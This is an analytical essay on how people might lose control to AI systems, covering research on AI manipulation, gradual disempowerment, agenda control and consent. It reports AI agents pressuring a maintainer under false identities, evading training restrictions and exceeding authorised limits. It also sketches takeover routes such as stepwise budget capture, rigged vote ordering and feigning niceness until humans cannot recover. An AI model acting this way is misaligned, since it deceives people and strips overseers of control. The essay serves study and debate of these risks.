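Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. One group talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Another talked to a version with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive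 anyone. A third read one-sided information cards instead.

Telling the model to manipulate greatly increased its attempts. In the policy studies, it used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on what people believed and did. The model was less likely to change people's minds in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on most measures for policy and finance. The results were much weaker for health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The health cards were unusually effective, which may explain part of the difference.

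Both groups found people easiest to persuade about money. They also agree that having a goal matters more than having a set of tricks, so searching an AI adviser's reports for threats and flattery could miss most of its influence. An AI may also influence people without having a goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model changed people's opinions even though nobody had told the model to persuade them, and that the effect was stronger among people who initially disagreed with it.

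### Reasons to expect limits

The researchers in all these experiments paid people to take part. Outside a survey, most people won't spend 15 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot, which Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call a critical bottleneck. This should limit political campaigns that use chatbots to approach strangers, but not an AI that advises a minister, because the minister starts the conversation.

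The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their debater and canvasser experiments of five to ten months earlier. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, so much of the loss probably happens in the first few weeks.

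The fading of persuasive effects protects people best when they can revisit a decision. It would have helped little in the referendum, which needed a majority on only one day. An adviser that talks to a minister every week can also renew an effect before it wears off. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or level off, or whether the conversations start to annoy people. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence on the disposition to defer.

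The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than is commonly thought. They check what they hear against what they already believe, and they discount sources that have been wrong before or that stand to gain. Some evidence fits this. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which messages labelled as AI-written were no less persuasive. Mercier could reply that participants had no reason to distrust the system and cared little about the proposals. However, the same vigilance would lead people to trust an adviser with a long record of good advice.

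Another AI can also argue against the one trying to persuade people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters argued over three rounds, one for a true statement and one for a false one, and the human judges corrected their judgments as they listened. This suggests that a minister with an AI adviser should hear a second one argue against it. Weaker AI models didn't benefit in the same way, so he shouldn't leave the judging to one. However, the experiment used statements that were true or false, while disputes over spending are often about priorities. Debate would also help less if both advisers ran on one company's model, because that company decides which positions the model will argue for.

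The last limit is that none of these experiments included a request for authority, so their results can't safely be extended to one. A machine that asked for permanent control of the budget would make people question its motives far more than a charity asking for £1. People who give 21 pence more after a pleasant chat might respond to such a request by trusting the system less in everything else.

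A system would not need to make that request if a series of small, reasonable ones led to the same result. It might first offer to fill in the routine budget lines. A year later, it could suggest that its figures stand unless a minister objects within ten days. Later still, it could point out that the unit preparing alternative estimates costs £4 million and hasn't had a request in three years. A sensible minister might agree to both proposals and close the unit. He would keep his legal right to object but have nobody left to draw up a different budget.

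There is little direct evidence on whether people would go along with such a series. One of the eight strategies in the petition experiment led people through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge. It raised signatures by 20.6 points, within the range of 16 to 24 for the eight strategies, so going step by step was not unusually effective within one short conversation. Over several years, each step would have time to become normal before the next. But more people, including the staff of the unit about to close, would also have time to notice where the steps were leading.

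## Whether people would hand over control of their own accord

Several writers think that people could lose control of most important decisions through ordinary choices, even if no AI system persuades anybody and the systems that end up in charge don't want anything. For example, a minister could close the unit that prepares alternative budgets because hospitals need the money, without any AI system suggesting it.

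### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in six claims. The first is that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this. The second is that people keep them that way partly by deliberate action, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems need people to run. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers healthy and educated, and a dictator has to worry about whether soldiers will obey an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people even more than elections do, though people overlook it because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

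The third claim is that both protections weaken as AI does more of the work. For over a century, about 60% of the United States' output has gone to workers. Someone who wants coffee can buy it because she has wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what she wants. Her union couldn't threaten a strike, because the employer could replace its members overnight. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would resemble one funded by oil, whose government can neglect its citizens as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal.

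The fourth claim is that AI systems will act on existing bad incentives more effectively, for example by making addictive products more addictive. The fifth is that trouble in one social system spreads to the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but the government would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and citizens would depend on the government for everything they bought. The last claim is that people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to feed themselves.

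Things might go well for a long time before people lose control. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise in the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. People would therefore be getting richer during the years when they could most easily object.

The third claim is the most doubtful. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for half a century and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and still needs its workers. They could add that human officials pay the pensions and human police officers guard the polling stations. These examples show that a group can keep its influence without working when the state still runs on other people's labour, but no country has yet tried to run without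 human labour.

### Pressure from rivals

People who foresaw all this might still hand over control, because those who keep humans in charge could lose to those who don't. Suppose two rival countries each decide whether human officials must approve their AI systems' decisions. If both require approval, each scores 10. If only one requires it, the other acts faster and scores 12, while the one that requires it scores 6. If neither requires it, both make more mistakes and each scores 7. Each country scores higher by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does, so both drop it and score 7 instead of the 10 they would have scored by keeping it.

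These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If unapproved decisions went wrong so often that a country scored only 9 when it alone dropped approval, and 5 when both countries did, each would do better to keep approval. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks people would hand over control of their own accord. He describes a company whose staff at first check everything its AI produces. After months without a correction, managers drop the checks to save money. Staff also stop writing detailed descriptions of each advertisement they want, because it is quicker to ask the AI for a whole campaign based on past successes. The AI can do an open-ended task like that better if it has a bank account and can hire people, so the company gives it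 both. Competitors that refuse to do the same go out of business.

Hendrycks then applies the theory of evolution to the systems themselves. Natural selection requires variation, copying and differences in success, and a market for AI has all of these. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, because a system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law". A system can be selfish in this sense without having a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well, because this reduces human control.

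But selection can also produce obedience. Cattle are docile because farmers kept and bred the docile ones, and companies would likewise stop buying a system that embezzled from them. Selection favours whatever buyers can see and care about, so Hendrycks's argument is strongest for harms that fall on someone else and for problems that are hard for buyers to detect, such as a slow loss of control over their own decisions.

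Military rivalry probably creates the strongest pressure to hand over control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that a government that declines to use a superior AI system may look irresponsible. As a remedy, it suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. This makes sense because officers have sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying orders or distrusting a warning, and a country is safer if its enemy's officers can do the same.

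### Getting what people can measure

Competition explains why people would hand decisions to AI systems, but not why those systems would serve people badly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether he got it right.

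Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime will at first prevent some crime, but later it may find it easier to discourage complaints. Investors may own ever more valuable companies while their advisers only convince them that their money is having an effect. People will notice some of these failures and choose better measures. Christiano thinks the systems will eventually be too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people will correct them with other systems that also pursue something measurable. Some countries may refuse to keep relying on these systems, but they will fall behind economically and militarily.

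None of this requires a system with goals of its own, so the first half of Christiano's scenario is a version of the weak reading applied to a whole society. The public might not object, because if governments judge a system by how satisfied people say they are, people will say they are satisfied whether or not they have much influence over anything.

### Losing a vote without losing the right to vote

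In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and focus on decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way whenever their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

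Moon and Boudreaux describe ways AI can reduce people's power over a decision. In human disenfranchisement, automation removes people from the decision. If a five-member committee shrinks to three because software does the rest of the work, only three people still have any power to decide. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems become voting members. If they take two of the five seats, only one of the ten possible three-member majorities consists entirely of people. If they take three and always vote alike, the two remaining people can never change the result.

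The third way is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the choices that reach the people who do. Imagine that three ministers have to decide who will draft the national budget. They rank four candidates as follows:

| Minister | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Civil servants | AI system | Consultancy | Committee of MPs |
| Ben | Committee of MPs | Civil servants | AI system | Consultancy |
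| Carla | Consultancy | Committee of MPs | Civil servants | AI system |

All three ministers prefer the civil servants to the AI system. The AI system prepares the meeting and proposes that they compare two candidates at a time and drop the loser. The civil servants lose to the committee, which Ben and Carla prefer. The committee then loses to the consultancy, which Ana and Carla prefer, and the consultancy loses to the AI system, which Ana and Ben prefer. The ministers have voted honestly in every round, yet they have given the job to the AI system, which all three rank below the civil servants they dropped in the first round.

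The system could get the same result in a single vote by listing only itself and the consultancy as options. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. He thinks losing control this way could even feel like a relief.

Ana could defeat this by asking for one more vote, between the AI system and the civil servants, which the civil servants would win by three to nil. Agenda control therefore fails if someone can add an option and thinks to do so. The order of the votes also matters only when no candidate could beat each of the others in a direct vote. If one could, it would win in any order, and the system would have to keep it off the list. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies the same branch of mathematics to the opposite task,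 designing procedures through which groups of people can steer how developers build AI.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. An absolute monarchy also fits that description, so this measure has to be combined with a count of the coalition's human members. Even together, the measures don't show whether those humans still think for themselves. If Ana, Ben and Carla all voted as the system advised, every coalition would still be counted as entirely human.

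### Rights for AI, and writers who welcome succession

People might also give AI systems power because they believe the systems deserve it. Hendrycks suggests that some systems will develop human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments may then grant them rights, such as a right not to be deactivated. Each right would remove a way for people to take back control. A system that nobody may switch off can wait out its opponents, and one that owns property can pay for its own computers. The right to vote would be the most serious, because software can copy itself. In a country with 50 million human voters, 51 million copies of one system could outvote them all.

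In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems would be safer if they had limited rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They reason that a system people can switch off or retrain at will has little to lose by fighting them, whereas one with property and trading partners has a reason to avoid conflict. Such rights could plausibly help prevent violence, but they would also let capable systems grow rich lawfully, and Kulveit and colleagues expect wealth to bring influence over laws and culture. Some lawmakers already oppose legal rights for AI, and in 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids the state to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

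A few writers would welcome a complete handover. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future as children do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of intelligence, says people should aim to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. These writers value intelligence, experience or creativity whether or not it is human, and they think that clinging to control because of one's species resembles other kinds of prejudice.

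Their view is somewhat persuasive, since few people think ancient humans should have kept control of everything that came after them. But it depends heavily on whether the successors have experiences that matter, and nobody knows how to establish that. It also supports handing over control only to worthy successors, and competition doesn't select for worthiness.

Few people hold this view now, but training could make it more common. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A system that wanted rights would have a reason to encourage that belief, and a system trained only to be liked might also encourage it.

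### What AI desires would add

In most of these accounts, people would hand over the same decisions whatever the systems wanted, so by the test applied to the referendum, the systems' goals would not have caused the handover. Kulveit and colleagues write that people and institutions could give up control just by following their own incentives, without any deliberate action by an AI.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems that always do what people intend will tend to change those intentions, because a person with fewer and simpler aims is easier to satisfy. This is an intermediate case, in which people's wants change although the systems seek no power. In the paper's simulations, the systems changed people's goals drastically even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

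A weak influence could have a large effect if it always pushed in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 random events each push someone's opinion one step left or right. Most of them cancel out, and the person typically ends up about 100 steps from where she started. If an AI adviser also pushes her a tenth of a step to the right each time, its pushes add up to 1,000 steps. In reality, families and newspapers also push steadily in one direction rather than at random, so an adviser would often meet steady resistance.

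If systems did want influence, they could speed up a handover that was already under way. Hendrycks expects such systems to persuade their overseers to delegate more and to argue that an accessible off-switch is a needless liability. Because delegation would already make financial sense, they might rarely need to deceive anyone. But a system that pursued influence clumsily would slow the handover by frightening people, and managers would have more reason to keep human approval after a system had tried to avoid it.

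An AI's desires could also affect who gains power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) retells an animated story in which a superintelligent yogurt gives the US government a plan to clear the national debt and warns that officials must follow it exactly. They don't, and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which foresaw this failure, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue, then uses that power to leave for space. Carvalho, an economist, prefers to read the yogurt as the small group of people who will own advanced AI. He thinks that machines which do the work of labourers and soldiers would free this elite from its dependence on everybody else. If AI has no desires, then, much of the power that most people lose could go to a few other people, who might later lose it too, whereas a system with its own aims would have a reason to direct that power to itself.

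The difference would be greatest when people tried to take decisions back. In the second half of his scenario, Christiano supposes that training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well at first, because being useful and looking harmless is the best way to gain influence. Favouring systems that seem nice teaches them to seem nice. Once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation, these systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. A general might give an order and find that nothing happened. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagines people delegating to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He says people couldn't roll that back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want them to.

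A system with no aims wouldn't resist removal. It might still be very hard to remove because of the cost, the skills people had lost, and opposition from other people, but people have overcome such obstacles before. Desires are therefore unnecessary for most of the handover. They matter most at the end, when they could make it impossible for people to take back control.

### How much people have delegated so far

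AI companies are among the most willing to delegate work to AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the increase was still strikingly fast. Delegating AI development matters more than most delegation because, as Hendrycks points out, people who let AI systems develop the next generation have less influence over what that generation is like.

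Albania has gone further in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's website, as the minister for public procurement. He said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and so end corruption. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so it had only the powers he chose to give it, and he could take them back. If it did come to award contracts, the more immediate worry would be Rama's control over it, because a human minister can refuse an improper instruction or report it to the police.

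Ordinary workers hand over judgement in a less visible way. In a study published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Fewer than half said they were willing to trust AI systems, yet about two thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

### Reasons to expect people to refuse

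*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) argues that ceding power to AI is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. Most Americans don't seem eager to cede it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Most respondents accepted AI for forecasting the weather or developing medicines, but wanted it to play no part in religious advice or matchmaking.

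These answers suggest that people are unlikely for now to vote openly to give a machine permanent authority. They are weaker evidence about gradual delegation, because people in the Melbourne study relied on AI even though they distrusted it. People may also expect delegation to affect other people rather than themselves. Carvalho cites an earlier Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves.

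The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a rapid loss of control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and they expect people to spend more and more of their work specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. They argue that people can control a system without understanding or outthinking it, by limiting its access, monitoring it, and building in circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

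Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that competition punishes caution, arguing that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. The history of self-driving cars supports their argument. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the service, while Waymo, a more careful rival, kept expanding.

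Narayanan and Kapoor's view corresponds to the second set of numbers in the example of the two rival countries. That seems right for systems that often make visible mistakes, but a system that made fewer mistakes than its human supervisors would change the numbers. A company that kept people in charge would then be paying for oversight that mostly introduced errors. It would have to argue that people should decide even if they decide slightly worse, which rarely wins customers.

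The law gives companies another reason to keep someone in charge. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that must pay for its system's mistakes will want to know what the system is doing. But liability can also lead companies to keep people involved without giving them control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of "moral crumple zones", in which a human expert has little power over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame. It adds that people who receive too many requests for approval begin to approve them without thinking.

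In 2026, AI companies also took back some control from their own systems. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI suspended other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported later that month that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a very competitive market, so they are evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure.

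However, all of these interruptions followed conduct that alarmed people. An adviser that caused no incidents and satisfied its users would give nobody a similar reason to stop. OpenAI also decided on the pauses itself and could end them when it chose.

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February. Its safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new version dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may have judged correctly that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. But every company can reason the same way, as Kulveit and colleagues and Hendrycks predict.

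### When people can still take decisions back

People can delegate a great deal to AI without ceding control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

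People who hand decisions to AI can lose the skills they would need to change course. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each decision made without people weakens their capacity to make the next one, until they keep their votes and formal authority but can't contest what the systems decide. Carvalho thinks the decline could begin before AI is better than people. Students who expect AI to do accountancy have less reason to learn it, so a few years later trainees have fewer good accountants to learn from. Retraining is possible as long as some experts remain, but a ministry that lost its last experienced budget officials might need a decade to replace them.

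Dependence is a separate obstacle, because people may know how to do the work and still be unable to take it over in time. If one system handled tax, pensions and hospital payments, removing it could mean months without pensions. Boudreaux expects the cost and complexity of removal to grow as AI is used in more decisions. A government can limit its dependence by keeping a second supplier and not letting one system run everything, but both precautions cost money every year and show no benefit until something goes wrong.

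Even a country with the skill and the spare capacity might not use them if its rivals carried on. Unlike the other obstacles, this is one that a country can't remove just by preparing well. Removing it takes an agreement that each side can check, and checking whether humans really make the decisions is much harder than counting missiles. An inspector could confirm that an officer sits beside every launch system, but not that the officer ever disagrees with it.

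Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override a system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. A low rate of overrides could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is reading it. To find out which, a ministry could insert deliberate errors into a few recommendations and count how many its officials catch.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For the budget adviser, the most convincing test would be for officials to draft one budget in five without it. The result might be worse than the system's version, and ministers would have to accept that to keep the option of working without the system. If officials kept cancelling the exercise because they could no longer finish it on time, the country would have lost control of its budget before anyone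 called a referendum.

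## Whether consent counts when the system has shaped it

A country can come to depend on an AI system for its budget without agreeing to it, by letting its budget office decay until only the system can do the work. It can also vote to hand the budget over. The argument's fifth premise is that the handover would be a loss even after a vote, though it may seem that nobody can complain if most people got what they asked for.

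That may depend on how the voters came to say yes. Imagine three countries in which most adults have used AI assistants every day for ten years. In each one, 70% of voters then give an AI system irrevocable authority over the national budget. The countries differ only in what the assistants did beforehand:

- In the approval country, developers trained the assistants on users' ratings. Users liked confident recommendations, so the assistants learned to leave out the reasoning that would have helped people manage alone. By the tenth year, most people feel uneasy about making an important decision without help.
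- In the argument country, the assistants discussed the referendum with anyone who asked and gave only true and relevant arguments.
- In the competence country, the assistants never discussed the referendum. They filled in tax returns and planned bus routes, and people noticed that they were rarely wrong.

Someone who thinks people are well off when they get what they want would accept all three votes. Several philosophers have given reasons to reject at least one of them.

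### Selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill thought society should almost never interfere with a person's choices for that person's own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he defended the law's refusal to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He argued that people should be left alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. Staying in a job gives continuing evidence of this only if the worker is free to leave, which a slave is not. Mill also wrote that "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," because the seller uses his liberty once to give up every later use of it, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

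By this reasoning, all three votes are invalid because they are irrevocable, regardless of what the assistants did. But voters who gave up control of the budget would lose much less than someone who gave up control of their whole life. They would keep their jobs, their friends and their right to elect a parliament, although a parliament with no say over money can't do much. Mill accepted that people constantly have to agree to some limit on their freedom, and he gave no rule for how large a limit is too large.

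Another of Mill's principles fits the referendum better. He held that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns, but not when they act for somebody else. A slavery contract binds the person who signs it, whereas the referendum also binds the 30% who voted no and everyone born afterwards. Ordinary constitutions also bind dissenters and later generations, but most can be amended.

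### Living at someone's mercy

The political philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the power the vote creates. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over you. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests of the people under it. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave does what he likes, but only because the master lets him, so Pettit counts him as unfree. Agreeing to arbitrary power at the start doesn't make it acceptable. People have to be able to contest the holder's decisions later, with some prospect of success.

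On this view too, all three votes go wrong, however good the budgets are. But Pettit's account concerns power held by agents. Winter, for example, limits what people can do without dominating them. If a company can still retrain the budget system, the company has arbitrary power over the country. If nobody can change the system and it steers towards outcomes of its own, it is enough like a master for the account to apply. If it merely repeats patterns left by training, people would still have lost control of it, but it's doubtful that anybody would dominate them.

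*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) describes related views on which a person's autonomy, or self-government, consists partly in her social standing. On such a view, voters who reasoned faultlessly could still lose some autonomy by giving up their standing as the people who decide, even if no one became their master.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster objects to the idea that an outcome is good if it satisfies people's wants. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If getting what one wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences, because people have adjusted them to what they believe is possible. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, he asks why wants should decide what is just if the process that shaped them has already pre-empted the choice. Elster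 argues that people whose wants adapted without limit would be satisfied by anything, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a decision.

This weakens one argument for all three handovers. If most voters are still pleased ten years later, their pleasure is poor evidence for the handovers, because no other budget is available to them by then. Before the vote, the alternative was still available, so Elster's account applies only to people who had already lost the ability to manage without the system and decided that this ability was overrated. The approval country probably has many such people, and the competence country could have some too, because people who rarely do a task get worse at it even if the help is honest.

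Adjusting to one's limits can be sensible, as when a runner with a damaged knee deliberately learns to love swimming. Elster calls this character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explains how it differs from forming adaptive preferences. The difference can't be that only character planning is conscious, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry and nobody thinks hunger undermines their autonomy. Colburn proposes that adaptive preferences are bad because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The runner knows why she swims, but the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach.

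An electoral commission could try a rough version of Colburn's test. Before the ballot, it would tell a random sample of voters how developers had trained the assistants and how the training had affected users. In the competence country, people would learn that they trusted the assistants because the assistants were usually right, and they would presumably continue to trust them. If support in the approval country fell from 70% to 40%, much of it had depended on people not knowing about the training and its effects. If support didn't fall, the result would be less informative, because people might feel too dependent on the assistants to act on what they had learned.

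### Endorsing a desire and asking where it came from

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account concerns how a person regards her own desires. He compares three people addicted to the same drug. One hates the craving and wants to be rid of it. Another is glad of it and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about it. For Frankfurt, a person's will is free when she can ensure that the desire she acts on is the one she wants to act on.

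The contented majority in the approval country resemble the willing addict, since they rely on the assistants and are glad to. Their vote therefore expresses what they want on reflection, and an account that required only endorsement would have to accept it. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory of autonomy, agreed that someone could autonomously choose to live at another's command. Frankfurt requires somewhat more. In a passage quoted in a Pomona College lecture, he writes that a person lacks freedom of the will if the match between his desires is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The voters' desires would match because of their assistants' training, so the match would be neither chance nor their own doing.

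Endorsement can also come from the same source as the desire. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Under a theory that always favors the higher-level desire, she should suppress her reluctance, even though it looks more like her own. A voter in the approval country who feels briefly annoyed at being told what to do, then scolds herself for being irrational, may be in the same position.

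John Christman therefore asks how the desire developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Her lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection has to be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In the approval country, many people probably would have objected in the third year if they had noticed the assistants leaving out the reasoning. In the argument country, people attended to the process throughout.

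Hypothetical tests like this are hard to apply, since people disagree about what they would have done. A person can also dislike how a desire arose and still have good reason to keep it, as a pianist may love playing but hate the way she was taught. But researchers who measure situational disempowerment need some account of this kind to decide which values are authentically a person's own.

| Account | Approval country | Argument country | Competence country |
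|---|---|---|---|
| Getting what one wants | Consent counts | Consent counts | Consent counts |
| Endorsement alone | Counts for people glad to rely on the assistants | Counts | Counts |
| Adaptive preferences, with Colburn's test | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts, except where lost skill explains the vote |
| History of the desire | Doesn't count if people would have resisted | Counts | Counts if people would have accepted the loss of skill |
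| Mill on irrevocable choices | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Non-domination | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Colburn and Christman focus on how people came to consent, while Mill and Pettit focus on what they consented to. Anyone who accepts Mill's argument or Pettit's would reject the handover even if no assistant had influenced a voter. This makes the fifth premise easier to defend than it first appears, but the reason has little to do with AI shaping people's desires.

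The shaping matters more when people can revoke the authority they have granted. Mill would then have much less to object to, but Pettit would ask whether people could take the authority back in practice. Voters in the competence country might well be able to. Voters in the approval country would have the same legal power but would feel uneasy about using it without first asking an assistant.

### Manipulation with and without intentions

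Most people would say that the approval country's assistants manipulated the voters. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. An assistant that gave anxious users firmer recommendations because they rated firmness highly would fit both descriptions, provided the definition doesn't require intent.

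*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) examines four features that a definition of manipulation might include. An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them. The fourth feature is whether the influence harms them.

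An incentive alone isn't manipulation, because a system may never act on it. Harm is hard to measure without taking sides. One proposal is to check whether the person would have been better off on balance if the system hadn't acted, but supporters and opponents of the handover would disagree about that. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, disagree, arguing that a person can know exactly how a technique works and still fall victim to it. That seems right about a gambler who understands slot machines and keeps playing.

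True statements can also be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about several real, recent crashes. The argument country's vote is therefore sound only if its assistants gave the true arguments against the handover as readily as those for it. Even then, an assistant can make dozens of factual claims in one conversation, and a voter who can't check them is trusting the assistant's record rather than weighing its reasons, much like voters in the competence country.

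Intent is the hardest of the four features to apply to a system that wants nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but that a definition without it would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training. They cite a test by Kenton and colleagues, who ask whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Much the same test separates an adviser that aims at authority from one that only has habits.

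The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less strict definition of manipulation. She thinks a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Market manipulation has to be intentional under United States law, but not under British law. A company that trained assistants on ratings, knew the risk of manipulation and didn't check for it could be reckless in Baron's sense even if the assistants had no aims.

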